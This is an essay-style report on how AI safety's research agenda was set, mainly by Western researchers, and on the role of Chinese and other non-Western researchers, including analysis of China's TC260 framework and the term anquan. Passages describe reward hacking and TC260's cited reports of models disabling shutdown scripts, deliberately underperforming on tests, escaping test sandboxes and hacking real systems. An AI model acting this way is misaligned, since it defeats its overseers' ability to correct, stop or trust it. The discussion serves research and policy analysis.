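# Chinese and Other Non-Western Researchers in Defining AI Safety Research Problems

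## How AI safety acquired its list of problems

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, in research and in practice. It became a recognisable field in the mid-2010s, mainly in the United States and the United Kingdom. Researchers in many other countries now work on it, a good number of them in China. But counting people or papers doesn't show who decided what AI safety researchers study, because a researcher can spend a career on a problem that somebody else posed. That question matters most for researchers in China, Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America, most of whom entered the field after a few people in California and Oxford had drawn up its list of problems, in English, over about fifteen years.

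### From Friendly AI to five problems

An early, nearly book-length statement of the problem came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to design an AI that makes plans in the real world and helps people instead of harming them. Because he thought such systems might quickly improve far past the human level, he ruled out any safeguard that would work only while the machine remained limited or held false beliefs. In one scenario, people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in pure mathematics, and it wipes out humanity by turning the solar system into computing hardware for the task.

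Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the same worry into academic philosophy. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He reasoned that it would probably be powerful enough to defeat any attempt to interfere with it. It would also have no reason to change its top goal, because a system with goal X that switched to goal Y would make X less likely to be achieved. Everyone would then have to live with the goal its makers first gave it. If that goal were to manufacture paperclips, the machine would convert first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Citing Yudkowsky, Bostrom wanted the top goal to be friendliness, and he thought that at least all humans should get a significant share of the superintelligence's benefits.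 He left the question of how to divide them for later.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) then divided the argument into two named theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources.

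In December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six research topics, including value learning, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let its programmers correct it). A forum post that circulated the agenda, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, gives the questions behind it: how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent cooperates while its programmers repair the mistakes in their first version. These were questions for logicians and decision theorists, and researchers who trained neural networks would have found little to experiment on. MIRI also recruited, and its later paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the organisation's early work as technical research and "field building".

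The list that machine-learning researchers took up came from inside their own profession. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems in the ordinary terms of machine learning. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, a research group at Google; Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford University, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI. All four institutions lie around San Francisco Bay. The paper concerns accidents, by which its authors mean unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and they illustrate each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

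- **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Avoiding reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep a stray mobile phone, but it cannot ask the staff about every object it finds.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot may experiment with mopping techniques, but must never try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
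- **Robustness to distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designer could recognise good behaviour but checking for it often is impractical. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift cause harm even when the objective is correct, because the system is still learning, or has learned from too little data or the wrong data.

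How much of this came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky is debatable. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, argue that the 2016 paper turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda, and they trace its problem of side effects to the paperclip machine thought experiment. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* itself says that accidents can be discussed productively without scenarios of superintelligence. Olah (2016), who co-wrote it, announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

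The paper's references connect only part of the list directly to the two philosophers. On side effects, Amodei and colleagues credit an informal essay by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. They describe reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its own reward, and note that MIRI had already studied wireheading. For safe exploration and distributional shift, they review a sizeable machine-learning literature that neither philosopher had obviously influenced. The social ties were still close. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, gave Christiano a grant, and the paper's acknowledgements include several people from the circle around MIRI and the Oxford institute.

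"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets aside privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, listing them near the end as related problems with a line or two and a few references each. Abuse, the use of AI to attack or harm people, has since become central to the field, but fairness has not, for reasons that are part of the dispute over the field's boundary.

### The working vocabulary

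The robot dates from a period when researchers worked mostly on game-playing agents and image classifiers. Much of today's research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, translate or summarise. The standard reference for the terms is the glossary by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

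Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. These can differ, and Bengio and colleagues write that the relevant intentions and values may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and the developer uses their judgements as a reward signal in further training, which makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. The model therefore picks up the preferences of the people who judged its answers.

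A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and elicits harmful output, such as instructions for building a weapon. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and search for such weaknesses so that the developer can fix them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone can use to score and compare models, so the people who write it decide what counts as progress for everyone who uses it.

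The UK government defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, according to a definition quoted in coverage of the Bletchley summit by Out-Law News, a legal news service. The models that qualify therefore change over time. Many writers also include narrow systems in dangerous domains such as biology.

### Where the field ends

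In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), two philosophers at American universities, take a broad view of the field. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, a definition they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, auditing a biased hiring tool is AI safety work as much as studying whether a future system might resist being switched off.

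They think that most researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that many do not follow it in practice. They mainly argue against a narrower usage, the Catastrophic Conception, in which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems may cause. They also reject an Engineering Conception, which counts only work that uses safety engineering methods and so excludes most of what Bostrom wrote.

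They argue that a language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions, namely the text it learned from, and that most technical work on robustness or interpretability is not inherently tied to the size of the harm. They also argue that a field will do better if it ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent than if it demotes some before looking at them. In response to the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophe, they say that work on preventing it would have to be prioritized on its merits, and they suspect that it often would not merit priority.

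The explanatory argument is good. The practical one is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that somebody can compare the value of a bias audit with that of research on a machine that does not yet exist. People who hold the catastrophic view have usually made that comparison already and reached the opposite conclusion. The broad definition therefore leaves open who sets priorities, though they would now be ranking problems within the field instead of deciding which problems belong in it.

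Even under the Safety Conception, Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people it has already harmed, and on how it might help people flourish. They also observe that AI safety researchers take for granted that a given outcome is harmful and that they can measure it; work that challenges either assumption often falls outside the field. Contesting the list of problems may therefore not count as AI safety research.

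Publication patterns fit the narrower usage. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), whose lead author works in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 11% of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers in AI ethics, which studies issues such as discrimination and accountability. Some of that gap comes from the sorting, because Silva told the model to classify harms to people and groups as ethics and to reserve safety for highly capable systems and catastrophic risk.

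The co-authorship evidence does not depend on that definition. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers with keyword lists and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the tensions between the two camps. Critics trace the separation to the field's origins. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports their complaint that ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, made the field ideologically uniform and shut out other voices.

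The boundary of AI safety can shift within a year. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics from the 2026 edition to focus on risks that arise at the frontier, and left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. In a foreword to that edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote that for India and the Global South (the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia with little share in building frontier AI) safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. The boundary is also harder to draw in Chinese, because one word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security.

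Under the narrow definition of AI safety, which covers only catastrophic risks, much of the research from Africa and Latin America doesn't count as AI safety. Using that definition would settle the question of this research's influence before anyone looked at the evidence, so "AI safety" has its broad sense below, except where a source uses the narrow one.

### Who counts as non-Western

"Western" here means North America north of Mexico, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and "non-Western" means everywhere else. "Non-Western" is a poor term because it groups China, whose companies build some of the world's most capable models, with countries that build none. It also doesn't work for individual people and laboratories.

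Dawn Song earned her first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is a professor at Berkeley. Microsoft has long run a research laboratory in Beijing with a largely Chinese staff. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened a laboratory in California, where Dario Amodei worked on a speech recogniser for English and Mandarin before moving to Google and writing *Concrete Problems*. Zhang Ya-Qin, now at Tsinghua, has headed Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and served as president of Baidu.

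Whether Singapore counts as Western can change which side has the majority in a group. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a jointly written research agenda, lists a steering committee of fourteen members. Four work at American institutions, two at a Canadian one, five at Chinese ones and three in Singapore. The committee has a non-Western majority of eight to six if Singapore counts as non-Western, and a Western majority of nine to five if it counts as Western because its scientists work in English and in close contact with American laboratories. Japan is a similar case, since it is in Asia but belongs to the G7 group of rich democracies. Both count as non-Western below, but neither belongs to the Global South.

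This report classifies researchers by institution. A researcher counts as Chinese, Kenyan or American according to the employer or university on the paper, unless the text says otherwise. If an institution's owner and location are in different countries, the text gives both. Papers and committee lists print affiliations and seldom anything else about researchers, so readers can check the classification. But an affiliation doesn't show where else a researcher has studied or worked, or where a research question came from. Song's work counts as American and Zhang's as Chinese, although both have had careers on both sides of the Pacific. A professor in Beijing may have brought a research question home from a doctorate in California, and a laboratory in Nairobi may have taken one from a funder in San Francisco.

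## What it means to define a research problem

A researcher can contribute to a field in at least four ways: working on a problem as someone else formulated it, changing that formulation, posing a new problem, or getting others to adopt a formulation. Only the last three give the researcher a say in what the field studies.

Every research problem has a framing, which is a choice of what counts as the harm, what causes it and what would be an acceptable solution. Researchers make or inherit that choice before they begin. The tests in this table depend on those three parts of the framing.

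| Activity | Test for a paper | Test for a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Working on a problem as given | Replace the paper's statement of the problem with the one in the earlier work it builds on. The methods and results still make sense. | The participant speaks to items that others put on the agenda and changes none of them. |
| Changing the formulation | The paper addresses a known problem but changes the harm, the cause or the acceptable solution, so that the same behaviour now counts as a failure where it used to count as a success, or the reverse. | At the participant's request, the final text differs from the draft in what it would take to satisfy it. |
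| Posing a new problem | Suppose that researchers had solved everything on the existing list. The paper's question would still be open. | The participant adds an item that nobody could settle by settling the others. |
| Getting others to adopt the formulation | People with no tie to the team change their own questions, definitions or methods, and their papers show where the change came from. | Organisations that did not propose the wording later use it to plan or fund their own research. |

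*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) reformulated at least one problem when it widened wireheading to reward hacking. Reward hacking also covers systems that exploit a loophole without tampering with their reward signal.

In *The Development of an Autonomous Social Science Tradition in Asia*, the Malaysian sociologist Syed Hussein Alatas gives an example of a new problem from his own career. Around 1966, he began to ask why hundreds of colonial writers, over about four centuries, had called the people of Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines lazy. His question was about the writers, so a study of how hard those people worked could not have answered it. He found the existing concepts unsuitable and had to develop one of his own, colonial capitalism.

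Adoption is harder to establish, because researchers cite many papers without changing their own work, and two groups can reach the same formulation independently. Adoption also measures influence rather than merit, since a bad formulation can spread too. Meetings are harder to judge than papers because organisers tend to publish the final statement but not the drafts. Outsiders can seldom learn more from a list of signatories than who took part.

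### Theory from the North, data from the South

Whole disciplines can get stuck working on problems that others have defined. In *Knowledge of Africa, Knowledge by Africans*, the Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji (2008) called research in Africa "extraverted", or externally oriented. He meant that African scholars too often investigate what interests a Western audience, publish mostly in journals outside the continent, and write in European languages that most of their compatriots do not understand. Even the journals published in Africa have more readers elsewhere. Each scholar therefore has a "vertical" discussion with counterparts in the North, at the expense of "horizontal" discussions with other African scholars.

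According to INFLIBNET's *Endogenous Knowledge*, an Indian teaching text on Hountondji, extraversion involves a division of labour in which African scholars collect data, Northern scholars use it to improve their theories, and Africa imports the theories. In *Intellectual Imperialism*, Syed Hussein Alatas (2000) compared the same pattern in South-East Asia to the rubber trade, in which Malaya grew the rubber, factories in England made it into tyres, and Malaya bought the tyres. In the state of Kelantan, he met a traditional healer who had given British writers information that they published without acknowledging him.

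Hountondji took the idea from dependency theory, which explains the South's underdevelopment by the way colonial powers attached the region to the world market. *Social sciences internationally*, a paper on the centre and periphery of those disciplines, follows the analogy between economic and academic life but finds that it has limits. One difference is that a country that exports data, unlike one that exports latex, still has the data afterwards but loses practice in making theories.

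Hountondji recommended German research on Africa as a model. German scholars wrote in German and argued mainly with one another about questions their community shared. They published in English or French when they wanted a wider audience, and foreigners translated the debates they cared about. He thought Africa's first step would be to formulate original "problematics", sets of problems that draw on both international scholarship and African experience. He conceded that his description would have been a better fit for the Africa of fifty years earlier, and that the continent now had some very good universities.

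A research problem can be original without being local. Hountondji first became known for attacking the assumption that African philosophers should spend their careers describing their ancestors' worldviews, and he counted African work on mathematical logic as African philosophy. By the same reasoning, a Kenyan who poses a general problem about reward hacking has defined a research problem just as much as one who poses a problem about Kenya.

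In *The captive mind in development studies*, Syed Hussein Alatas (1972) tried to explain why scholars keep accepting other people's research problems after colonial rule has ended. He argued that Asian social scientists imitated Western work uncritically at every stage of research, including when they set problems. He compared this to the demonstration effect in economics, in which people who repeatedly see prestigious goods buy them whether or not the goods are useful.

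One of Alatas's examples concerns the American economist Everett Hagen, who asked why farmers in Burma and India dug with a hoe when he assumed a spade would be more productive. Hagen concluded that they could not use a spade efficiently until they could afford shoes. Alatas replied that on terraced rice slopes the South-East Asian hoe, the *changkol*, digs faster than a spade and also scrapes and trims the banks. Hagen was trying to explain why the farmers lacked a better tool when they already had one.

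Builders in Singapore and Malaysia installed Western bathtubs, although people there wash by pouring water over themselves, and nobody manufactured a small raised basin that would have suited this method. Alatas called this the potential-elimination effect, in which an imported solution spreads and the alternative is never developed. Such losses are almost invisible in research because unasked questions can't be cited.

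The captive mind is close to useless, though, for diagnosing individual scholars. Gitanjali Joshua's *Captive Mind* lists ten traits that Alatas gave it, one of which is being unaware that it is captive, so a scholar cannot disprove the charge by denying it. Joshua adds that a scholar may have good reasons for choosing a topic that is popular abroad, so the choice does not prove captivity.

Alatas tried a more useful check with his students in Singapore. He read them an article on education in another Asian country, replacing the country's name with "Singapore", and the whole class thought it described their own schools. If a paper is just as convincing after its place names are changed, its setting played no part in the argument, which is a defect in a paper on schools but not in one on algebra.

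His son, the sociologist Syed Farid Alatas (2008), in *Intellectual and Structural Challenges to Academic Dependency*, put more weight on institutions. In a state of academic dependency, some scholarly communities develop by their own criteria, and others can develop only as a reflection of the first. He lists six things on which the dependent communities rely:

- ideas;
- the media that carry ideas;
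- the technology of education;
- aid for research and teaching;
- investment in education;
- demand for their skills in the countries that dominate scholarship.

The result is a division of labour in which scholars in the dominant countries (in his account, the United States, Britain and France) produce theory, study other countries and make comparisons, while scholars elsewhere mostly write empirical studies of single cases at home. Japan is a great economic power but produces relatively little social science that others use, so wealth alone does not decide who sets the questions. This weakens any argument that China's spending on AI must give its researchers a say in setting them.

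Some sociologists reject the theory of academic dependency. Piotr Sztompka treated such dependency as a mere reflection of wider divisions in the world, and a reply in Global Dialogue's *Academic Dependency* (2011) defended the theory as a research tradition with a long history in both North and South. Beigel finds no agreement on how a country could escape dependency, largely because so few people have studied academic careers in the periphery. Keim (2011) describes at least one encouraging case, the growth of an autonomous sociology in South Africa. All of this work is mainly about the social sciences and humanities, where the subject matter differs between countries, so the theories may fit computer science less well.

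### How a community answers criticism

Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, worked out what a research community needs if criticism is to correct its mistakes. She starts from a gap between data and theory. Data alone never single out one hypothesis, because scientists need background assumptions to decide what the data are evidence for, and some of those assumptions have no evidence behind them. The only check on them is criticism, from within the community or from other communities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), an entry that she wrote and later revised, Longino gives four conditions:

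- **Venues.** The community provides places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- **Uptake of criticism.** Beliefs in the community change over time in a way that is sensitive to the criticism. Lee and Schunn add that members can also respond with new data, reasons and arguments.
- **Public standards.** Critics can find out by what standards the community judges work.
- **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** Every perspective starts with a claim to a hearing, and loses equal standing only by failing to engage with criticism or respond to it.

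Longino requires a community to respond to a proposal, but not to adopt it. A community that examines a proposal from Lagos and rejects it with reasons has responded, although a community whose beliefs never changed under any criticism would fail her condition. So even if hardly anyone adopts a framing, the field may still have responded to it, and one has to look for that response before concluding that the field ignored it.

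Equality of authority can fail even when no one is rude or sceptical. Philosophers call it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Christopher Hookway, a British philosopher, pointed out that a person can suffer a related wrong without asserting anything. For example, a student asks a question to move a discussion forward, but the teacher takes it as a request for information and simply answers it. The teacher may trust the student completely on matters of fact, but does not treat the student as a participant in the inquiry who can raise a question worth pursuing. The Kelantan healer was in much the same position, since the British writers relied on his knowledge but gave him no part in deciding what to ask.

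### Whether more kinds of people make a better list

Suppose that a better list of problems is one that omits fewer serious harms and ranks the rest more sensibly. The argument that a wider range of people would produce one needs five premises:

1. Evidence alone does not settle which problems belong on the list.
2. People's circumstances affect which harms they notice and which assumptions they question.
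3. The people who now draw up the list live and work in similar circumstances, so they tend to miss or undervalue the same things.
4. People from elsewhere would raise some of those things.
5. The field would examine what they raised, keep the good proposals and drop the bad ones.

The usual reply is that technical problems are the same everywhere. An AI system that exploits a flaw in its reward function in London will do the same in Lagos, and a proof about it holds in both cities. On this view, involving more countries would add researchers but would not lead to different research questions.

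The reply is right about solutions, and Syed Hussein Alatas agreed with it. He wrote that radio may become part of Philippine life, but nobody can make the physics of radio Philippine. However, he denied that science also tells people what to study. Someone could investigate the toenail in a perfectly scientific way, but the significance of the work would still have to be judged from outside science. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher likewise held that there is no absolute standard for ranking research projects. He proposed that research agendas should match what a representative and well-informed body would choose. Critics objected that democracies decide nationally while research has effects worldwide, and that privately funded research is outside democratic control. Both objections apply to AI safety, where companies and donors pay for much of the work.

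The reply that AI safety problems are universal is stronger for catastrophes. If an AI system might kill everyone, people everywhere have the same reason to prevent that. Few would dispute that the outcome would be a harm, but people could still disagree widely about how likely it is, which causes deserve study, and what else people should give up to prevent it.

Circumstances plainly affect what people notice in farming, as Hagen's spade shows. Their effect is less obvious when the subject is a property of an algorithm, because researchers in Nairobi and Berkeley can read the same textbooks and run the same code. Living in a place also doesn't guarantee that people will notice how it differs from others, since the Singapore students failed to notice that the schools in the article were not theirs.

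"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mentions fairness, privacy and abuse before setting them aside, so Amodei and his co-authors were aware of some problems outside their list despite their similar circumstances. A wider group might have chosen differently, so those circumstances may still have mattered, but in this case they would have affected which problems the researchers prioritized more than which ones they noticed.

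Some evidence from American universities supports the claim that newcomers would raise different things. In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) analysed nearly all US doctoral recipients and their dissertations over three decades, and found that students from underrepresented groups innovated at higher rates than students from the majority. However, these were groups within one country, and an original dissertation does not necessarily pose a better problem. Hountondji gives another reason for caution in his attack on the "unanimist illusion", the belief that everyone in a small or traditional society thinks alike. One Kenyan on a committee cannot supply the Kenyan view, because Kenyans disagree with one another.

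The premise most likely to fail is that the field would recognise a good proposal when it received one. Hofstra and colleagues also found that others discounted novel work by underrepresented students, and that this work was less likely to earn them academic posts. Rolin (2021) reports Longino's view that diverse perspectives are necessary for vigorous criticism. They are not sufficient, however, and a more varied membership may change very little without the four conditions.

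Bringing everyone into the same conversation could even do some harm. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built mathematical models of research communities and found that sparsely connected ones were more likely to settle on the correct hypothesis, because they took longer to agree and so kept considering alternatives. But the effect is fragile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later modellers made it disappear by adding more researchers or by making one hypothesis much more promising than the other.

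The universality reply therefore succeeds where everyone already agrees on the harm, the cause and what would count as a solution, but not where any of these depends on language, law or how people live. It applies to only part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the algorithm is the same in every country but the preferences of the people who judge the model's answers vary.

### An invented case from Nairobi

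Suppose a team in Nairobi takes an English safety benchmark of 800 requests that a chatbot ought to refuse, sorted into eight categories of harm. The team translates it into Swahili and reports that several models refuse less often in Swahili than in English. This work is useful and may expose a real danger, but it takes the problem as given, because the whole paper would still stand if the English benchmark's account of harm replaced the team's.

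While translating, the team notices that the categories do not fit. The fraud requests involve cheques and credit cards, but the people the team has in mind pay by phone. Replacing these with mobile payments changes the examples but not the formulation of the problem, since helping a fraudster is a failure either way.

For the medical requests, however, the team changed the formulation of the problem as well as the language. The English benchmark scored any refusal to discuss drug doses as safe, because its designers assumed that the person could ask a doctor. The team argues that a refusal can do harm where the nearest clinic is a day's journey away, so it fails the refusal and passes a careful answer instead. If the team had only translated the benchmark, the Swahili scores would have looked complete, and no one would have noticed that another way of scoring was missing.

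The team then builds its own benchmark, with a category that the English one lacks. In the households it studies, several people share one phone and one chatbot account, and the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. A woman asks how to leave a violent husband. The next day he asks for a recipe, and the reply draws on what she wrote. Neither of them made a harmful request, so a model that handled all 800 items perfectly could still put her in danger. The English benchmark doesn't cover this problem, but privacy research may already have, so the team would have to read that literature before claiming the problem was new.

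After publication, a company in California adds the Swahili translations to its tests, thanks the team, and keeps the original categories and scoring. Hountondji would have recognised this arrangement, in which the company takes the data without changing how the problem is formulated. At a workshop, a member of the team asks why a refusal should count as safe. Like the teacher in Hookway's example, the chair kindly explains how the scoring works.

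The team's definition would be adopted if, for example, a group in Manila with no tie to the team started to count needless medical refusals as failures and credited the team with the idea. The English benchmark's designers might also change their own scoring, because people in rural Montana live a long way from a doctor too. If they instead keep the old scoring and publish their reasons, perhaps that careful answers about doses are too easy to abuse, the team will have received the kind of response that Longino asks for, but the designers' definition of the problem will still stand.

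## One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish safety, which concerns harm that a system does through accident or poor design, from security, which concerns people who attack it. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. Writers who want to be exact add a word in front, as in *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity), *shuju anquan* (data security), *neirong anquan* (content security) and *guojia anquan* (national security). Chinese engineers can therefore tell a malfunction from a break-in as easily as anyone. But the Chinese name for the field, *rengong zhineng anquan* or "AI *anquan*", does not narrow the meaning this way, so an official body can list almost any harm under it.

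A good example is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a voluntary guide to AI risks from TC260, the national committee that drafts China's main technical standards on AI safety. The committee lists several risks inherent in the technology, including invented answers, attacks that trick a model into producing illegal information, biased algorithms, leaks of personal data, and models that deceive the people testing them. In China, illegal information includes political speech that the state forbids. The committee also lists broken supply chains, and blames unnamed countries that use export controls to cut off chips and software. An English-speaking reader would probably divide these risks among AI safety, cybersecurity, content moderation, ethics, privacy, and trade policy.

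### What the translator decides

The word *anquan* appears twice on the framework's title page, which TC260 prints in Chinese and English side by side. The English translates it as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. English readers therefore see a cybersecurity committee that has moved into AI safety, while Chinese readers see the same word for the committee's field and the document's subject.

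Other translators chose differently. When the first version came out in September 2024, China Daily (2024), a state-owned newspaper, described it to English readers as a framework on "artificial intelligence security". AGORA, Georgetown University's database of AI policy documents, lists the same text as *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, so a search for "AI safety" would find it in the database but not in the newspaper. A set of commitments that Chinese companies signed uses both words. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a report on a Chinese technology news site, reproduces the bilingual text, in which the single *anquan* of the Chinese title is translated as "Security and Safety".

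The choice of English word can also damage an argument. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, opens its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025) by comparing AI *anquan* with the older network *anquan* and data *anquan*. It writes that AI has more complicated sources of risk, less developed defences and more difficult testing. In Chinese, all three are kinds of *anquan*. If a translator writes that AI safety is harder than cybersecurity and data security, that connection disappears, and CAICT seems to be comparing separate fields. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, calls the document a "safety/security" report in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. That is accurate, but readers must still work out which sense applies in each sentence,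 and they can only do so from the harms the writer lists.

### Controllable and out of control

Two other words are similarly ambiguous. *Kekong* (可控) means controllable, and *shikong* (失控) means out of control or loss of control. Neither specifies who has control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies observes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a round of comments by China specialists, that *kekong* has long appeared throughout Chinese AI policy. It may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

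Officials often call for technology that is *anquan* (safe or secure), reliable and *kekong* (controllable). Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, evaluates models and reports on AI safety work in China in an English newsletter, AI Safety in China. The newsletter interpreted one use of this slogan, in an essay on national security, as suggesting concern about losing control of AI. But an official who only wanted Chinese offices to run on Chinese chips could have used the same slogan. The newsletter also translated *anquan* first as "safe/secure" and then simply as "safe", which makes the inference look stronger than it is.

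*Shikong* is closer to what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. People also use the word when a car skids. TC260 uses it in a principle on preventing loss of control, which ends with the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times. The committee also uses it when a single robot among many goes wrong in a warehouse or on a production line, so counting uses of the word would group such faults with threats to humanity.

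### Three versions of one framework

TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC guided the framework, and TC260 released it with the national computer emergency response centre, which is also under the CAC. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has not hurried to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and keeps its influence by updating the framework annually. Companies do not have to follow the framework, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

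| Version | Risks | Changes and emphases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Bias, misinformation, cybersecurity problems, easier access to biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control over advanced AI | Two main groups: risks inherent in the technology and risks in its use |
| 2.0, September 2025 | The same two groups, plus "derivative" risks that follow from the use of AI, such as effects on employment and ethics | Basic principles for trustworthy AI, and more attention to catastrophic risks |
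| 3.0, September 2026 | All three groups, with separate headings for agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), for robots and for effects on cybersecurity | Accounts of models that resist shutdown or break out of tests; an appendix on managing agents |

Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, described version 2.0 as a move from a static list of risks to managing an AI system throughout its life. Wen attributes the new headings in version 3.0 to the spread of agents from late 2025. An agent's online actions can now affect the physical world, while earlier rules mostly dealt with what moved from society onto the internet.

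The framework included loss of control from the start, but TC260 made it much more concrete in 2026 with version 3.0. The committee warns that a model pursuing a task may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A text box cites industry reports that some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, some recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it, and some broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into real systems to raise their scores. In the preface, the committee adds that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape human foresight and control.

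In this part of the list, TC260 works with problems that other researchers had already posed. A model that disables its shutdown script lacks corrigibility, which MIRI put on its agenda in 2014, and a model that breaks into other computers to get a better score is reward hacking.

TC260 also covers supply chains, where it treats restrictions on chip exports to China as a safety risk, while an American official who imposes them may regard them as a safety measure. The committee criticizes closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone, keep the rules opaque and make outside checks difficult. It also worries that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that nobody can repair every copy. China's leading developers mostly release open models, and *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they have promoted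 them partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them. The criticism of closed models therefore suits Chinese companies, but it is still a fair point about who can check a safeguard.

### Medium-to-low priority

TC260 recommends grading a risk by the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is and how widely they use it. In a November 2025 report, which AI Safety in China summarises, CAICT ranked kinds of risk by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It gave high priority to harms that are serious, likely and already visible in current systems. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries got medium priority because they are likely but less severe. CAICT gave medium-to-low priority to self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It considered this harm very severe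 but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The ranking depends heavily on the third variable, maturity. A risk from a system that nobody has built yet scores low on both likelihood and maturity, so the scheme marks it down twice for nearly the same reason. Multiplying only severity by probability could put the same risk at the top of the list. The events that TC260 describes in version 3.0 also make "unlikely in the near term" harder to defend, at least for the milder forms of loss of control.

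CAICT nonetheless tests for such risks, or plans to. According to ChinAI, its first AI safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered models' appetite for power and anti-human inclinations. The results CAICT published during 2025 covered only hallucinations and models that write code. In February 2026, it released a second version of the benchmark, adding a "frontier safety" part that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. However, according to AI Safety in China, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in the new benchmark, and it was unclear when CAICT would test for the rest.

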